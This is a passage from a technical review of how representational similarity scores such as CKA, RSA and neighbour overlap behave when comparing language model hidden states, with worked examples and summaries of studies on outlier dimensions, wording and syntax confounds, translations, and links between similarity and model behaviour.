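Scores also depend on which texts are drawn from the population. Xiong and colleagues compared four image networks and six recordings from monkeys' brains, using many random samples of images and units. With small samples, the estimated distances between the ten systems changed so much from one sample to the next that different systems could look equivalent. The way the variance of CKA depended on the sample sizes also differed greatly between settings, so an error estimate from one study is a poor guide to another. These experiments used images,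 and scores for texts could vary more or less.

A study can measure this scatter by recomputing its scores on many random subsets of its own texts. For neighbour overlap, $k$ should shrink with the subset so that $k/n$ stays the same. The usual bootstrap needs more care because it draws $n$ texts with replacement and so produces copies. A text and its copy are nearest neighbours in both representations, which inflates the overlap. Debiased CKA removes the $n$ diagonal entries, which compare each text with itself, but a bootstrap sample contains on average $n-1$ ordered pairs of copies, which add back nearly as many such comparisons. The calculation therefore has to leave out all pairs of copies. Resampling measures only the scatter within one collection, so testing whether a result for film reviews also holds for news requires a second collection.

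## Scores driven by outlier dimensions, shared wording or topic

Shuffled controls and resampling show whether a score is above chance and how much it depends on the sample of texts, but neither identifies what the two representations have in common. A few very large coordinates can push a score close to 0 or 1, whatever the texts mean. Two models can also agree because some texts share words, sentence structure or a topic.

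### One large dimension

In the earlier example of four sentences about a film and a restaurant, the hidden state held only the topic. With a sentiment weight of $w=0.5$ in the reference, CKA was 0.97. Suppose the hidden state also has a second, much larger coordinate, which is +10 for sentences A and D and −10 for B and C. This coordinate correlates with neither topic nor sentiment. $X^\top X$ now has 4 and 400 on its diagonal, $Y^\top X$ still has only one nonzero entry, 4, and

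$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+400^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+1^2}} \approx 0.01$$

The topic is as easy to read as before, because the first coordinate hasn't changed. Neighbour overlap with $k=1$ doesn't help, since it falls from 1 to 0 when A's nearest neighbour among the hidden states changes from B to D. Even if the extra coordinate is only twice as large as the topic coordinate, CKA falls to 0.24.

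A large coordinate that both representations share can also raise the score. Suppose the hidden state encodes topic and the reference encodes only sentiment, so that they have nothing in common. If both are then given a coordinate of ±10 that depends on sentence length, CKA rises above 0.999. The score is high because both representations separate the sentences by length, so it would be wrong to treat it as evidence about meaning.

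A hundred copies of a coordinate contribute as much to the similarity matrix as one coordinate ten times larger. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can drive linear CKA towards zero for two networks that compute the same function. If a representation has 50 equally strong, uncorrelated coordinates and one of them is copied without limit, CKA with the original falls towards $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that strong irrelevant noise spread over many dimensions can also reduce CKA between otherwise identical representations, to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ original dimensions and $n$ inputs. With 5 original dimensions and 512 texts, this is about 0.10.

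A single text can also be an outlier. Suppose that 512 hidden states effectively vary along 50 directions, and that one of them moves very far away in a new direction. The centred similarity matrix then reflects almost only the contrast between that text and the rest. For a typical text, CKA between the old and new states tends to about $\sqrt{50}/511$, or 0.014, even though the other 511 states have not moved. Neighbour overlap stays at about 0.996, because the move affects only that text and the few texts that had it as a neighbour. Neighbour-based scores therefore protect against outlying texts, though not against outlying coordinates.

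According to Murphy and colleagues' summary, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the points, and that it can be deliberately set to almost any value without changing what the network does. This is possible because a direction that dominates the distances between points can have no effect on later layers. So a CKA score, whether high or low, is poor evidence of whether two networks work alike.

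### Outliers in real language models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many principal components account for 90% of the variance in the hidden states of nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences.

| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
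| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In the first three models, one component dominates the middle layers. Researchers call such a representation *anisotropic*, meaning its vectors spread very unequally over the available directions. A few coordinates with enormous values cause this. In Qwen2.5 1.5B the largest value in the middle layers is around 8,000, while in Llama 3 8B values reach only 30 to 40.

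If one component holds 90% of the variance, everything else in the hidden state can contribute at most 0.11 to linear CKA. But the other information is still there, since a linear probe on the middle layers of all three models identified a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, with 96% to 97% accuracy, about the same as in Llama. CKA could therefore dip in the middle layers of Pythia but not in those of Llama, even if both models represented the texts equally well.

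The choice of token also matters. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found values in Llama 2 7B that were more than a thousand times the layer's average magnitude. These values occur in a few fixed coordinates, mainly on the first token and on tokens with little meaning of their own, such as a full stop. They appear in an early layer, persist through the middle layers and shrink towards the end, as later layers add values of the opposite sign. An and colleagues argue that the outliers help regulate attention. Other tokens attend strongly to the outlier tokens but copy little from them, so an attention head can use them to limit what it adds.

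Outliers on the first token can make a similarity score reflect the lengths of texts instead of their meanings. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero, averaging over tokens gives about 100 for a text of 10 tokens and 50 for a text of 20. The largest coordinate of the averaged vector then depends almost entirely on the number of tokens. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this. Outliers on punctuation are harder to avoid in studies that take the hidden state at a colon, as the in-context learning study does.

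The last layer has outliers of a different kind. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that each of eight models had between 4 and 38 dimensions that take extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers. In most of the models, they raise the probability of very common words, such as "the" and "in". This is a sensible default for predicting text but has little to do with what a sentence is about.

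### What each remedy discards

The remedies differ in what they remove along with the outliers. Applied to the hidden state in the four-sentence example, three common ones give these results:

| Treatment | CKA | Neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0 | nothing |
| Centring | 0.01 | 0 | the average vector |
| Standardising each coordinate | 0.69 | tie | how much each coordinate varies |
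| Removing the largest coordinate | 0.97 | 1 | everything in that coordinate |

Centring subtracts the average vector from each text's vector, which removes a large value only if all texts share it. CKA includes this step, but cosine similarity does not. The first example in this report had three texts with cosine similarities of 0.8, 0 and −0.6. If each vector gains a third coordinate of 10, these become 0.998, 0.990 and 0.984. The order stays the same because the three vectors had the same length. If the lengths differ, the order can change, and so can a text's nearest neighbours. Centring the vectors before computing cosines is therefore worthwhile, and it loses no information about how the texts differ.

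Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation helps in the example, but it also gives the irrelevant coordinate the same weight as the topic coordinate. In real hidden states, it amplifies coordinates that hardly vary. The result also depends on the axes. If we first rotate the example's hidden states by 45 degrees, both coordinates vary equally, so standardising leaves CKA at 0.01. Standardising is useful for language models only because their outliers happen to lie along individual coordinates, and it gives up the rotation invariance that was a reason for using CKA.

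In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the five highest-variance coordinates before computing CKA. This is the most direct remedy, but five is arbitrary, and in a model without outliers those coordinates may hold useful content. Macocco and colleagues measured how much models rely on their outlier dimensions. Setting the 38 outlier dimensions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero lowered its next-word prediction accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the outliers in OPT 13B and Gemma 9B lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the same number of random dimensions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

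Removing information that the model uses is acceptable when testing whether the remaining dimensions arrange texts by meaning, because a preference for common next words is irrelevant to that test. But the conclusion then applies only to the remaining dimensions, not to the whole hidden state.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) uses a milder alternative, clipping values at the 5th and 95th percentiles, so a large coordinate keeps its sign but loses most of its size. If a coordinate is extreme for every text, clipping also removes the differences between texts in that coordinate.

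Acevedo and colleagues also use a score based on ranks:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\bar r_{A\to B} + \bar r_{B\to A}}{n}$$

Here $\bar r_{A\to B}$ is the average rank, in space $B$, of each text's nearest neighbour in space $A$. The score is about 0 for unrelated spaces and 1 if all nearest neighbours coincide. A score of 0.7 on 2,000 texts means that a nearest neighbour in one space ranks on average about 300th in the other, so high scores are easier to reach than with neighbour overlap. Ranks discard how much closer one text is than another, and they limit the effect of a few distant texts. They don't correct for a dominant coordinate, because it changes the distances from which the ranks are computed.

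Centring is also necessary with the score from Acevedo and colleagues. They scale each vector to length 1 before computing distances, so shifting all the original vectors by the same amount can change the distance ranks, just as it can with cosine similarity. They say such a shift doesn't affect their score, but this is true only for distances between unscaled vectors.

No single remedy is right for every model, but computing the score with and without the largest coordinates takes little effort and shows whether the conclusion depends on them.

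### Similarity that comes from the input

Two networks can arrange inputs alike simply because both preserve the similarities already present in the inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, give an example with ResNet-18, an image network. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to every weight of a trained one. They also compared two related networks, one trained on a large image collection and a copy of it trained further on the small images of CIFAR-10. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for the two related networks.

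Their correction starts from the similarity matrix of the raw inputs, $K^0$. It finds the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits a layer's similarity matrix $K$ and subtracts it:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

Cui and colleagues apply the same step to the other network. $K'$ may no longer be a valid similarity matrix, so they set its negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale it before computing CKA. After the correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the related ones 0.72, which is the expected order.

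With only 20 images, small-sample inflation may account for some of the original 0.99, and a shuffled control would have shown how much. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, all 50 pairs did with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, either none or 28% did, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% did with either version. The correction helps mainly in early layers, where the input has most influence.

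The method assumes that a layer's similarities depend linearly on the input similarities. Cui and colleagues tested this assumption on ResNet-18 by adding squared and higher-order terms. These terms explained slightly more in deep layers and hardly anything more elsewhere. The test would need to be repeated for language models.

For text, one must first decide what input similarity means. The share of words that two texts have in common is an obvious choice, and the average of their token vectors before the first layer is another. With RSA and an ordinary correlation, regressing out such a measure amounts to a partial correlation,

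$$r_{XY\cdot W} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XW}\,r_{YW}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XW}^2)(1-r_{YW}^2)}}$$

where $W$ stands for the wording. If the hidden states and the sentence embeddings have an RSA of 0.5, and each has an RSA of 0.6 with shared words, the corrected value is 0.22. If each has an RSA of 0.7 with shared words, it is only 0.02.

Texts with similar meanings tend to use the same words, so correcting for shared wording also removes any agreement about meaning that coincides with it. A corrected value near zero therefore does not prove that the original match came from wording alone. A value well above zero is more informative, though a crude measure of wording may leave some of its effect in place. Fully separating wording from meaning requires texts in which the two vary independently.

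### Paraphrases, scrambled sentences and nonsense

Wu and Khosla (2026) created such texts in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They compared 16 models, including BERT-type encoders and decoders from the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, by applying RSA to hidden states from the second-to-last layer, averaged over tokens. In each pair, one model received 750 ordinary sentences, and the other received either the same sentences or an altered version of them.

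| Input to the other model | RSA |
|---|---|
| Same sentence | 0.47 |
| Paraphrase | 0.44 |
| Same words in scrambled order | 0.22 |
| Content words only, shuffled | 0.21 |

Scrambling the sentences lowered the match more than paraphrasing them did. This is good evidence that the match depends partly on what the whole sentence expresses, because paraphrasing would have lowered it more if wording produced the match. But almost half of the match remains when each sentence is reduced to a shuffled list of its content words. Such a list still reveals the topic, so this part of the match may come from the topic, the words or both.

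In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched nearly as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases. Paraphrases caught up in later layers, while scrambled sentences fell behind in the middle layers. An early-layer match with a sentence encoder may therefore reflect little more than which words a text contains.

Some of the drop could also come from models handling scrambled input erratically because it is unusual. In a separate test, Wu and Khosla gave both models the same input. RSA was 0.38 for word lists, 0.34 for nonsense sentences that kept ordinary grammar but had invented words in place of content words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words, which have neither meaning nor sentence structure. Natural sentences scored higher than all of these, but 0.31 is still a lot of agreement for such input. It may come from spelling, length and the way the invented words break into tokens.

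The same point holds for meaningful sentences. Wu and Khosla built 150 groups of 50 sentences that expressed the same proposition in different words and structures. RSA within these groups averaged 0.50, slightly above the 0.48 for sentences with different meanings. They take this as a sign that agreement extends beyond broad contrasts between unrelated sentences. But two models can also reach an RSA of 0.50 on texts that hardly differ in meaning, so the similarity must come from wording, structure or tone. When the sentences in each group shared a structure but varied in content, RSA was only 0.33.

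Some changes in meaning barely affect the score. Wu and Khosla swapped the roles in sentences, for example changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president". They then compared one model's distances between the original sentences with the other model's distances from the original to the altered sentences. The match hardly fell, nor did it fall much when they reversed the order of two sentences. A high score is therefore possible even when hidden states barely distinguish who did what to whom.

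Changing the logic of a sentence had a much larger effect. Changes such as turning "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" into "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" lowered the match from 0.43 to 0.18 on average. Wu and Khosla conclude that the models' shared arrangement follows the logical interpretation. This is less certain than the drop suggests, because the change also replaces a word, whereas swapping roles keeps every word. However, the gap grows with depth, which a difference in words alone would not easily explain.

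On ordinary web text, models agree mostly on broad differences between texts. RSA was about 0.53 across all pairs of texts, but about 0.10 when Wu and Khosla counted only pairs in which one text was among the nearest 0.5% to the other. Part of this drop comes from selecting pairs that either model places close together. Many of these pairs are close in only one model, which by itself lowers the correlation. Even so, the result suggests that models can get a fairly high score on a collection with many topics while disagreeing about texts on the same topic.

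The same controls would work when comparing a decoder with a sentence encoder. The encoder receives the original texts, while the decoder receives paraphrases in one run and scrambled versions in another. If a layer's score stays high with paraphrases but drops sharply with scrambled versions, shared words cannot be the main reason for the match.

### Removing syntax or meaning from the hidden states

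Acevedo and colleagues altered the hidden states instead of the texts. They studied DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 English sentences of 6 to 10 words. Each sentence had a "syntax twin", an unrelated sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech. For example, "A clever fox hid behind a bush" is a syntax twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn". Each original sentence also had an English paraphrase and translations into six languages.

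The rank-based score measures whether the original sentences have the same neighbours as their partners. For syntax twins, it was above 0.7 in every layer when the hidden states of the last six tokens were joined into one long vector, and above 0.4 when they were averaged. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again only in the last layer. Randomly matched sentences scored about 0 in every layer. Shared syntax alone can therefore produce a high score in any layer, while similarity between paraphrases takes several layers to develop.

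To remove the syntax, they averaged the hidden states of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. Meaning varies across those sentences, so it should largely cancel out. If $s$ is this average, they replace the hidden state $x$ by

$$x - \frac{x\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

which removes the part of $x$ that points along $s$. For meaning, they did the same with the average of the sentence's six translations. As a control, they removed an average that belonged to a different sentence.

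Removing the translation average strongly reduced the similarity of paraphrases, mostly in the middle layers, and removing a mismatched average reduced it less. The similarity of syntax twins changed no more than it did with a mismatched average. Two further tests used the best layer for each condition. One checked whether a linear probe could identify the sentence's sequence of parts of speech. The other checked whether the sentence's own paraphrase was among the three closest sentences.

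| Removed from the hidden state | Syntax probe | Paraphrase among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Translation average | 85% | 66% |
| Syntax average | 10% | 90% |
| Mismatched translation average | 85% | 83% |
| Mismatched syntax average | 81% | 85% |

Removing syntax made it easier to find a sentence's paraphrase, but it lowered the rank-based similarity between the sentences and their paraphrases. Both can happen because a sentence can move closer to its own paraphrase while the arrangement of the other sentences around it changes. A lower rank-based similarity after removing syntax therefore doesn't prove that meaning was also lost.

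Subtracting the whole average translation vector, instead of only the projection onto it, can create similarity that wasn't there before. If a sentence and its paraphrase have almost no component along that vector, subtracting it from both gives them a new component in common. Acevedo and colleagues saw the score rise sharply for this reason.

The method separates meaning from syntax but not from topic, because translations of a sentence share both meaning and topic. The averages also account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the hidden states in the middle layers, so they miss much of the content. To test whether a match with BGE M3 depends on syntax, one could remove the syntax average from the decoder's hidden states and recompute the score. If the score falls no further than it does when a mismatched average is removed, the match probably doesn't depend on syntax.

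### Translations

Translation changes nearly all the words while keeping the meaning. Zhou and colleagues, whose maps between single-language models an earlier section described, also computed linear CKA between those models on translated sentences. The models had separate vocabularies and training texts. These are averages over 36 language pairs at the last layer, on the FLORES collection of translations:

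| Vector for each text | Correct pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens, later tokens weighted more | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Plain average over tokens | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Single words matched with their translations | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Five larger models from different research groups, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, gave similar scores of 0.71 for correct pairs and 0.18 for shuffled ones. Shared vocabulary cannot explain these gaps, except through names, numbers and loanwords.

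Shuffling breaks every link between a sentence and its translation, including their shared topic and the tendency of long sentences to have long translations. The gap therefore doesn't isolate the correspondence in meaning, as Zhou and colleagues say it does. Length is probably not the main factor, because CKA rose when later tokens were given more weight, which reduces the influence of an outlier on the first token. Single words also showed a clear gap.

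Shared topic is harder to rule out as an explanation for the scores. Zhou and colleagues report that CKA changes little with depth, and the layers they compared include the embedding layer, where attention has not yet combined any words. An average of separate word vectors therefore seems to be enough to produce most of the match. Such an average indicates what a sentence is about but not who did what to whom.

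Similar syntax also contributes to high CKA scores. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and across the 36 language pairs it fell as syntax became less alike (rank correlation −0.64). The translations have much the same meaning in every pair, so CKA should not vary this much if it measured only shared meaning. Differences in model quality may explain some of the variation, since models that predicted their own language better also matched better, but syntactic distance remained the stronger predictor when Zhou and colleagues considered both.

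BGE M3 is multilingual, so the same design could be used to compare it with a decoder. The decoder would read the texts in French and BGE M3 would read them in English, which would remove most of the shared wording. Shuffling only among texts of similar length on the same topic would give a stricter baseline, and a score above it would be much harder to attribute to wording, length or topic.

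## What a matching score shows about the information a model holds and uses

Suppose a layer's score against BGE M3 has passed all these controls. It is well above the score for shuffled pairs, it does not depend on a few large coordinates, and it holds up when the decoder reads a translation. A researcher interested in, say, the sentiment of reviews could still mean three different things by saying that the layer represents it. Each claim needs its own evidence:

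| Claim | Direct evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state contains the sentiment | A probe or learned map recovers it on new texts | Whether it affects distances between texts, or the output |
| Sentiment organises the space | A kernel score on the unmapped vectors exceeds its controls | Which property produced the match, and whether the model uses it |
| The model uses the sentiment | Changing it in the hidden state changes the output as predicted | Whether it also reaches the output by other routes |

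Kernel scores are most directly evidence of how a model's hidden states organise information. It is less obvious what they imply about which information the states contain or whether the model uses it, because a probe can read directions that hardly affect the distances between texts, and later layers can ignore directions that dominate those distances.

### CKA as an average over properties

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that CKA measures how well linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over many possible properties. Take any property that assigns a number to each of $n$ texts, such as +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and call the list of numbers $z$. A linear readout $Xw$ gives each text a weighted sum of its coordinates. For centred $X$, choose the weights $w$ that maximise

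$$\frac{1}{n}\,z^\top Xw - \frac{b}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards outputs that follow the property, and the second penalises large weights. The solution is $w = X^\top z/(bn)$, so the outputs are $XX^\top z = Kz$, up to a constant factor. Each text's output is a sum of all the texts' property values, weighted by how similar those texts are to it. The sentence embeddings give $Lz$ in the same way, and the inner product of the two lists of outputs is $z^\top KLz$.

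If the entries of $z$ are random and uncorrelated, with equal variance, the average of this inner product is proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(KL)$, the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two representations' scores against themselves gives CKA. Other penalties give other scores. For example, if the two representations have equal width, penalising the size of the outputs instead of the weights gives the mean squared canonical correlation from CCA.

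The average can hide complete disagreement about one property. In the example of four sentences about a film and a restaurant, the hidden state held only the topic, and the reference held the topic and 0.5 times the sentiment. After centring, the four sentences allow only three independent properties. With each property scaled to length 1, the readouts are:

| Property | Squared length of $Kz$ (hidden state) | Squared length of $Lz$ (reference) | Inner product |
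|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Topic × sentiment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 17 | 16 |

CKA is $16/\sqrt{16 \times 17} = 0.97$. The readouts agree perfectly on topic, but the hidden state's readout of sentiment is zero for every sentence. This barely lowers the score because sentiment accounts for only 1 of the reference's 17 units. A set of 512 texts can vary in 511 independent properties, and CKA gives most weight to those with the most variance, regardless of which one the researcher cares about.

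Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing readouts for a single chosen property may suit tests of a specific hypothesis. A normalised version is the cosine between the two lists of outputs,

$$\frac{z^\top KLz}{\lVert Kz\rVert\,\lVert Lz\rVert}$$

With sentiment labels as $z$, this measures whether the hidden states and the sentence embeddings sort the reviews by sentiment in the same way. The calculation should leave out the diagonals of $K$ and $L$. Otherwise each text's own label contributes to its output, and two sets of wide random vectors would appear similar, as they do with ordinary CKA.

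Harvey and colleagues also derive best-case and worst-case scores, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac{1}{2}(KL+LK)$. The worst-case score is of limited use as a safeguard because it is zero or below whenever there is some property that neither representation encodes. Most collections will have such a property, and it may be one that nobody cares about.

### Usable information

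Whether two representations contain the same information also depends on how powerful a readout one allows. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this dependence explicit. They choose a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones, and define the usable information that a representation $Z$ has about a property $Y$ as

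$$U = \ell_0 - \ell_Z$$

Here $\ell_Z$ is the lowest loss any member of the family achieves predicting $Y$ from $Z$, and $\ell_0$ is the lowest loss without input. A hidden state can fully determine a property and still give a linear predictor no usable information about it, as when the property is the product of two coordinates.

Two representations are functionally similar for a property if neither adds usable information about that property to what the other provides. They are representationally similar if neither adds usable information about the whole input. In practice, Almudévar and Ortega measure representational similarity by finding the best permitted map from each representation to the other, calculating the share of variance each map explains, and taking the lower share. Allowing more flexible maps can raise this score but never lower it, so two representations may look different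 when only rotations are permitted and nearly identical when any linear map is.

Among simple feed-forward image networks, CKA closely tracked the variance explained by a rotation with uniform scaling ($R^2 = 0.94$, compared with 0.91 for RSA and 0.65 for SVCCA). This supports treating CKA as a rough estimate of how well a fairly rigid map would fit, although none of the 58 models in the study was a transformer.

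Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every property that the input determines, provided each representation can be recovered from the other without loss. A score near 1 does not guarantee this. In the four-sentence example, CKA is 0.97, but the hidden state explains only 80% of the reference's variance, and all of the sentiment is in the missing 20%. CKA is higher because it in effect squares the variances, which gives the smaller one even less weight.

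The converse does not hold, because in their experiments pairs of layers often supported the same task equally well despite low representational similarity. The task needed only part of what each layer contained. A decoder and a sentence encoder are probably such a pair. The decoder's hidden state may contain everything in the sentence embedding and much that nobody could recover from the embedding. Taking the lower of the scores in the two directions would then give a poor result, even though the claim that the hidden state contains the sentence's meaning depends only on the score from hidden state to embedding.

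### Tests with known answers

*ReSi* tests how closely scores follow differences in behaviour between real models, which the theory leaves open. It covers 24 measures on text, image and graph networks. For text, it uses versions of BERT, ALBERT and the decoder SmolLM2 1.7B, fine-tuned on film reviews (SST-2) or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of its six tests check whether models score as less similar when their accuracy or individual predictions differ more. Three check whether a measure can tell apart groups of models that were trained differently: on correct or random labels, with or without a token that leaks the answer, and on clean or altered text. The last checks whether layers of the same model score as less similar the further apart they are.

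CKA ranked first of the 24 measures across all the text tests, but eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. The results behind such a ranking can be uneven, as the published breakdown for BERT on SST-2 shows. The neighbour measure in that breakdown is the Jaccard version of neighbour overlap.

| Test, BERT on SST-2 | CKA | Neighbour measure | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy (correlation) | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0 |
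| Difference in predictions (correlation) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Correct or random labels (precision–recall area) | 0.59 | 0.35 | about 0.29 |
| Leaked answers (precision–recall area) | 0.38 | 0.64 | about 0.29 |
| Clean or altered text (precision–recall area) | 0.61 | 0.39 | about 0.44 |
| Distance between layers (correlation) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

The study design determines the chance scores in the last column. With three groups of five models, 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, so a measure that ranked pairs at random would score about 0.29. The test with altered text has only two groups, which raises the chance score to about 0.44.

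Both scores have moderate, statistically significant correlations with differences in predictions, so they contain some information about behaviour. Neither predicts differences in accuracy. The test with leaked answers is the most direct test of what information a model uses, because it compares models that rely on different features of the same text. On that test, the neighbour measure did much better than CKA, which was only a little above chance. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that two models rely on the same features, even when they share an architecture, as all the models compared here do.

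Scores also show some connection to behaviour when models interact. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) regresses mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, on representational similarity and reports positive coefficients for linear CKA, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. This association could also arise because similar models often come from the same developer.

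Klabunde and colleagues argue that one should not generally expect representational and functional measures to correlate. The safest inference is from behaviour to representation. If two models' outputs differ and their final classification layers cannot account for the difference, their representations must differ at some layer. But a high similarity score does not guarantee similar outputs, because the measure may not capture the differences in representation that affect them.

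### Similar hidden states, different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) looked for this dissociation in 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems from four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). The researchers compared the models' hidden states at the last token of the input and averaged the results over all 91 pairs of models.

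They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They also compared the problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved to those that at least 10 solved.

| Comparison | CKA | Neighbour overlap, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Layers before correctness is readable | 0.875 | |
| Layers after correctness is readable | 0.274 | |
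| Hard problems (0–4 models correct) | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy problems (10–14 models correct) | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Untrained models with random weights | 0.864 | 0.592 |

Usama and Chang conclude that language models converge in how they encode their input but not in how they reason about it. The high scores on hard problems show that models can have similar representations of a problem without solving it. CKA was also higher between models that gave different answers (0.951) than between models that gave the same answer (0.906), the opposite of what we would expect if CKA tracked agreement in behaviour.

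The effect of difficulty varies by subject, though. Hard problems scored higher than easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 on misconceptions, but by a negligible 0.007 on everyday situations. In mathematics, hard problems scored lower, at 0.76 compared with 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They acknowledge that they formed this explanation after seeing the result.

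The study's CKA values call for caution because it used ordinary CKA and only 201 problems counted as hard. With 201 texts, random vectors as wide as the hidden states of Qwen2.5 1.5B and OLMo 2 7B would have a CKA of about 0.92. Real hidden states vary along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it may differ between the hard and easy sets. Neighbour overlap does not have this problem and was also higher on hard problems, so it is better evidence for the effect of difficulty.

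The gap between early and late layers is larger but harder to interpret. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.944 in middle layers and 0.917 in deep ones, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.274 after correctness becomes readable. Late layers prepare the next token and develop outlier dimensions that favour frequent words. Either could lower CKA between models that had solved a problem in the same way.

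The same study tested whether models share information about correctness and whether they use it. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time when applied to another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the models share little of this information. Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on. This changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that every model had solved, and 5.5% on the 224 easy problems.

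They describe the information as present but hardly used. The design is right for testing presence and use separately, but correctness is an odd property to test. A probe for correctness may mostly detect how hard a problem is, and a model doesn't need that information to pick an answer. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about whether models use the meaning of the text.

### Lowering CKA on purpose

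A more direct test is to change the score and observe the effect on behaviour. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) did this by inserting a linear layer into a trained image network. The layer initially left the hidden states unchanged. Further training then penalised the CKA between the original and transformed states while preserving task accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. By CKA, the transformed states were less similar to the originals than the states of separately trained ResNets matched by a linear layer were to each other, which averaged 0.92 in the same study.

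In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) applied a similar penalty to language models, aiming to train several small transformers that had learned different features and combine their predictions. Each new model's loss included its CKA with a randomly chosen earlier model. The penalty made the hidden states dissimilar, but on text unlike the training data, the combined models did no better than ordinary ones (a loss of 7.69 versus 7.68).

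To find out why, Yunis computed CKA between the models' gradients, which show how each hidden state would have to change to improve the prediction. The gradients were as similar as they had been without the penalty. Yunis concludes that the models had learned to satisfy the penalty while still making very similar predictions. Comparing the predicted probabilities directly would have been stronger evidence, but the conclusion is plausible because one dominant direction can lower CKA without changing anything that later layers use.

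In image classifiers, by contrast, the penalty also made the gradients less similar, and a linear probe on the combined networks reached 35.7% accuracy on a new dataset, compared with 29.8% for networks trained without the penalty. Lowering CKA can therefore accompany a real change in what networks learn, but a low score alone does not show whether such a change has occurred.

### Moving probes and activations between models

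If two models represent a property in the same way, a probe or intervention developed on one should work on the other, given a map between their representation spaces. Successful transfer would be stronger evidence of a shared representation than a high kernel score, because it tests that particular property.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred features from Gemma 2 2B to the 9-billion-parameter version. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Probes that used the same features in the larger model did almost as well as the original probes on most datasets, provided they were retrained on the larger model. The features therefore remained informative after the transfer, but this does not show whether the larger model uses them.

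The same study also transferred steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's output. Each vector was the difference between the average hidden states for English and for another language, and adding it made the model more likely to answer in that other language. In the larger model, the transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. An average over languages would have hidden this difference, and CKA can hide differences between properties in the same way because it averages over them.

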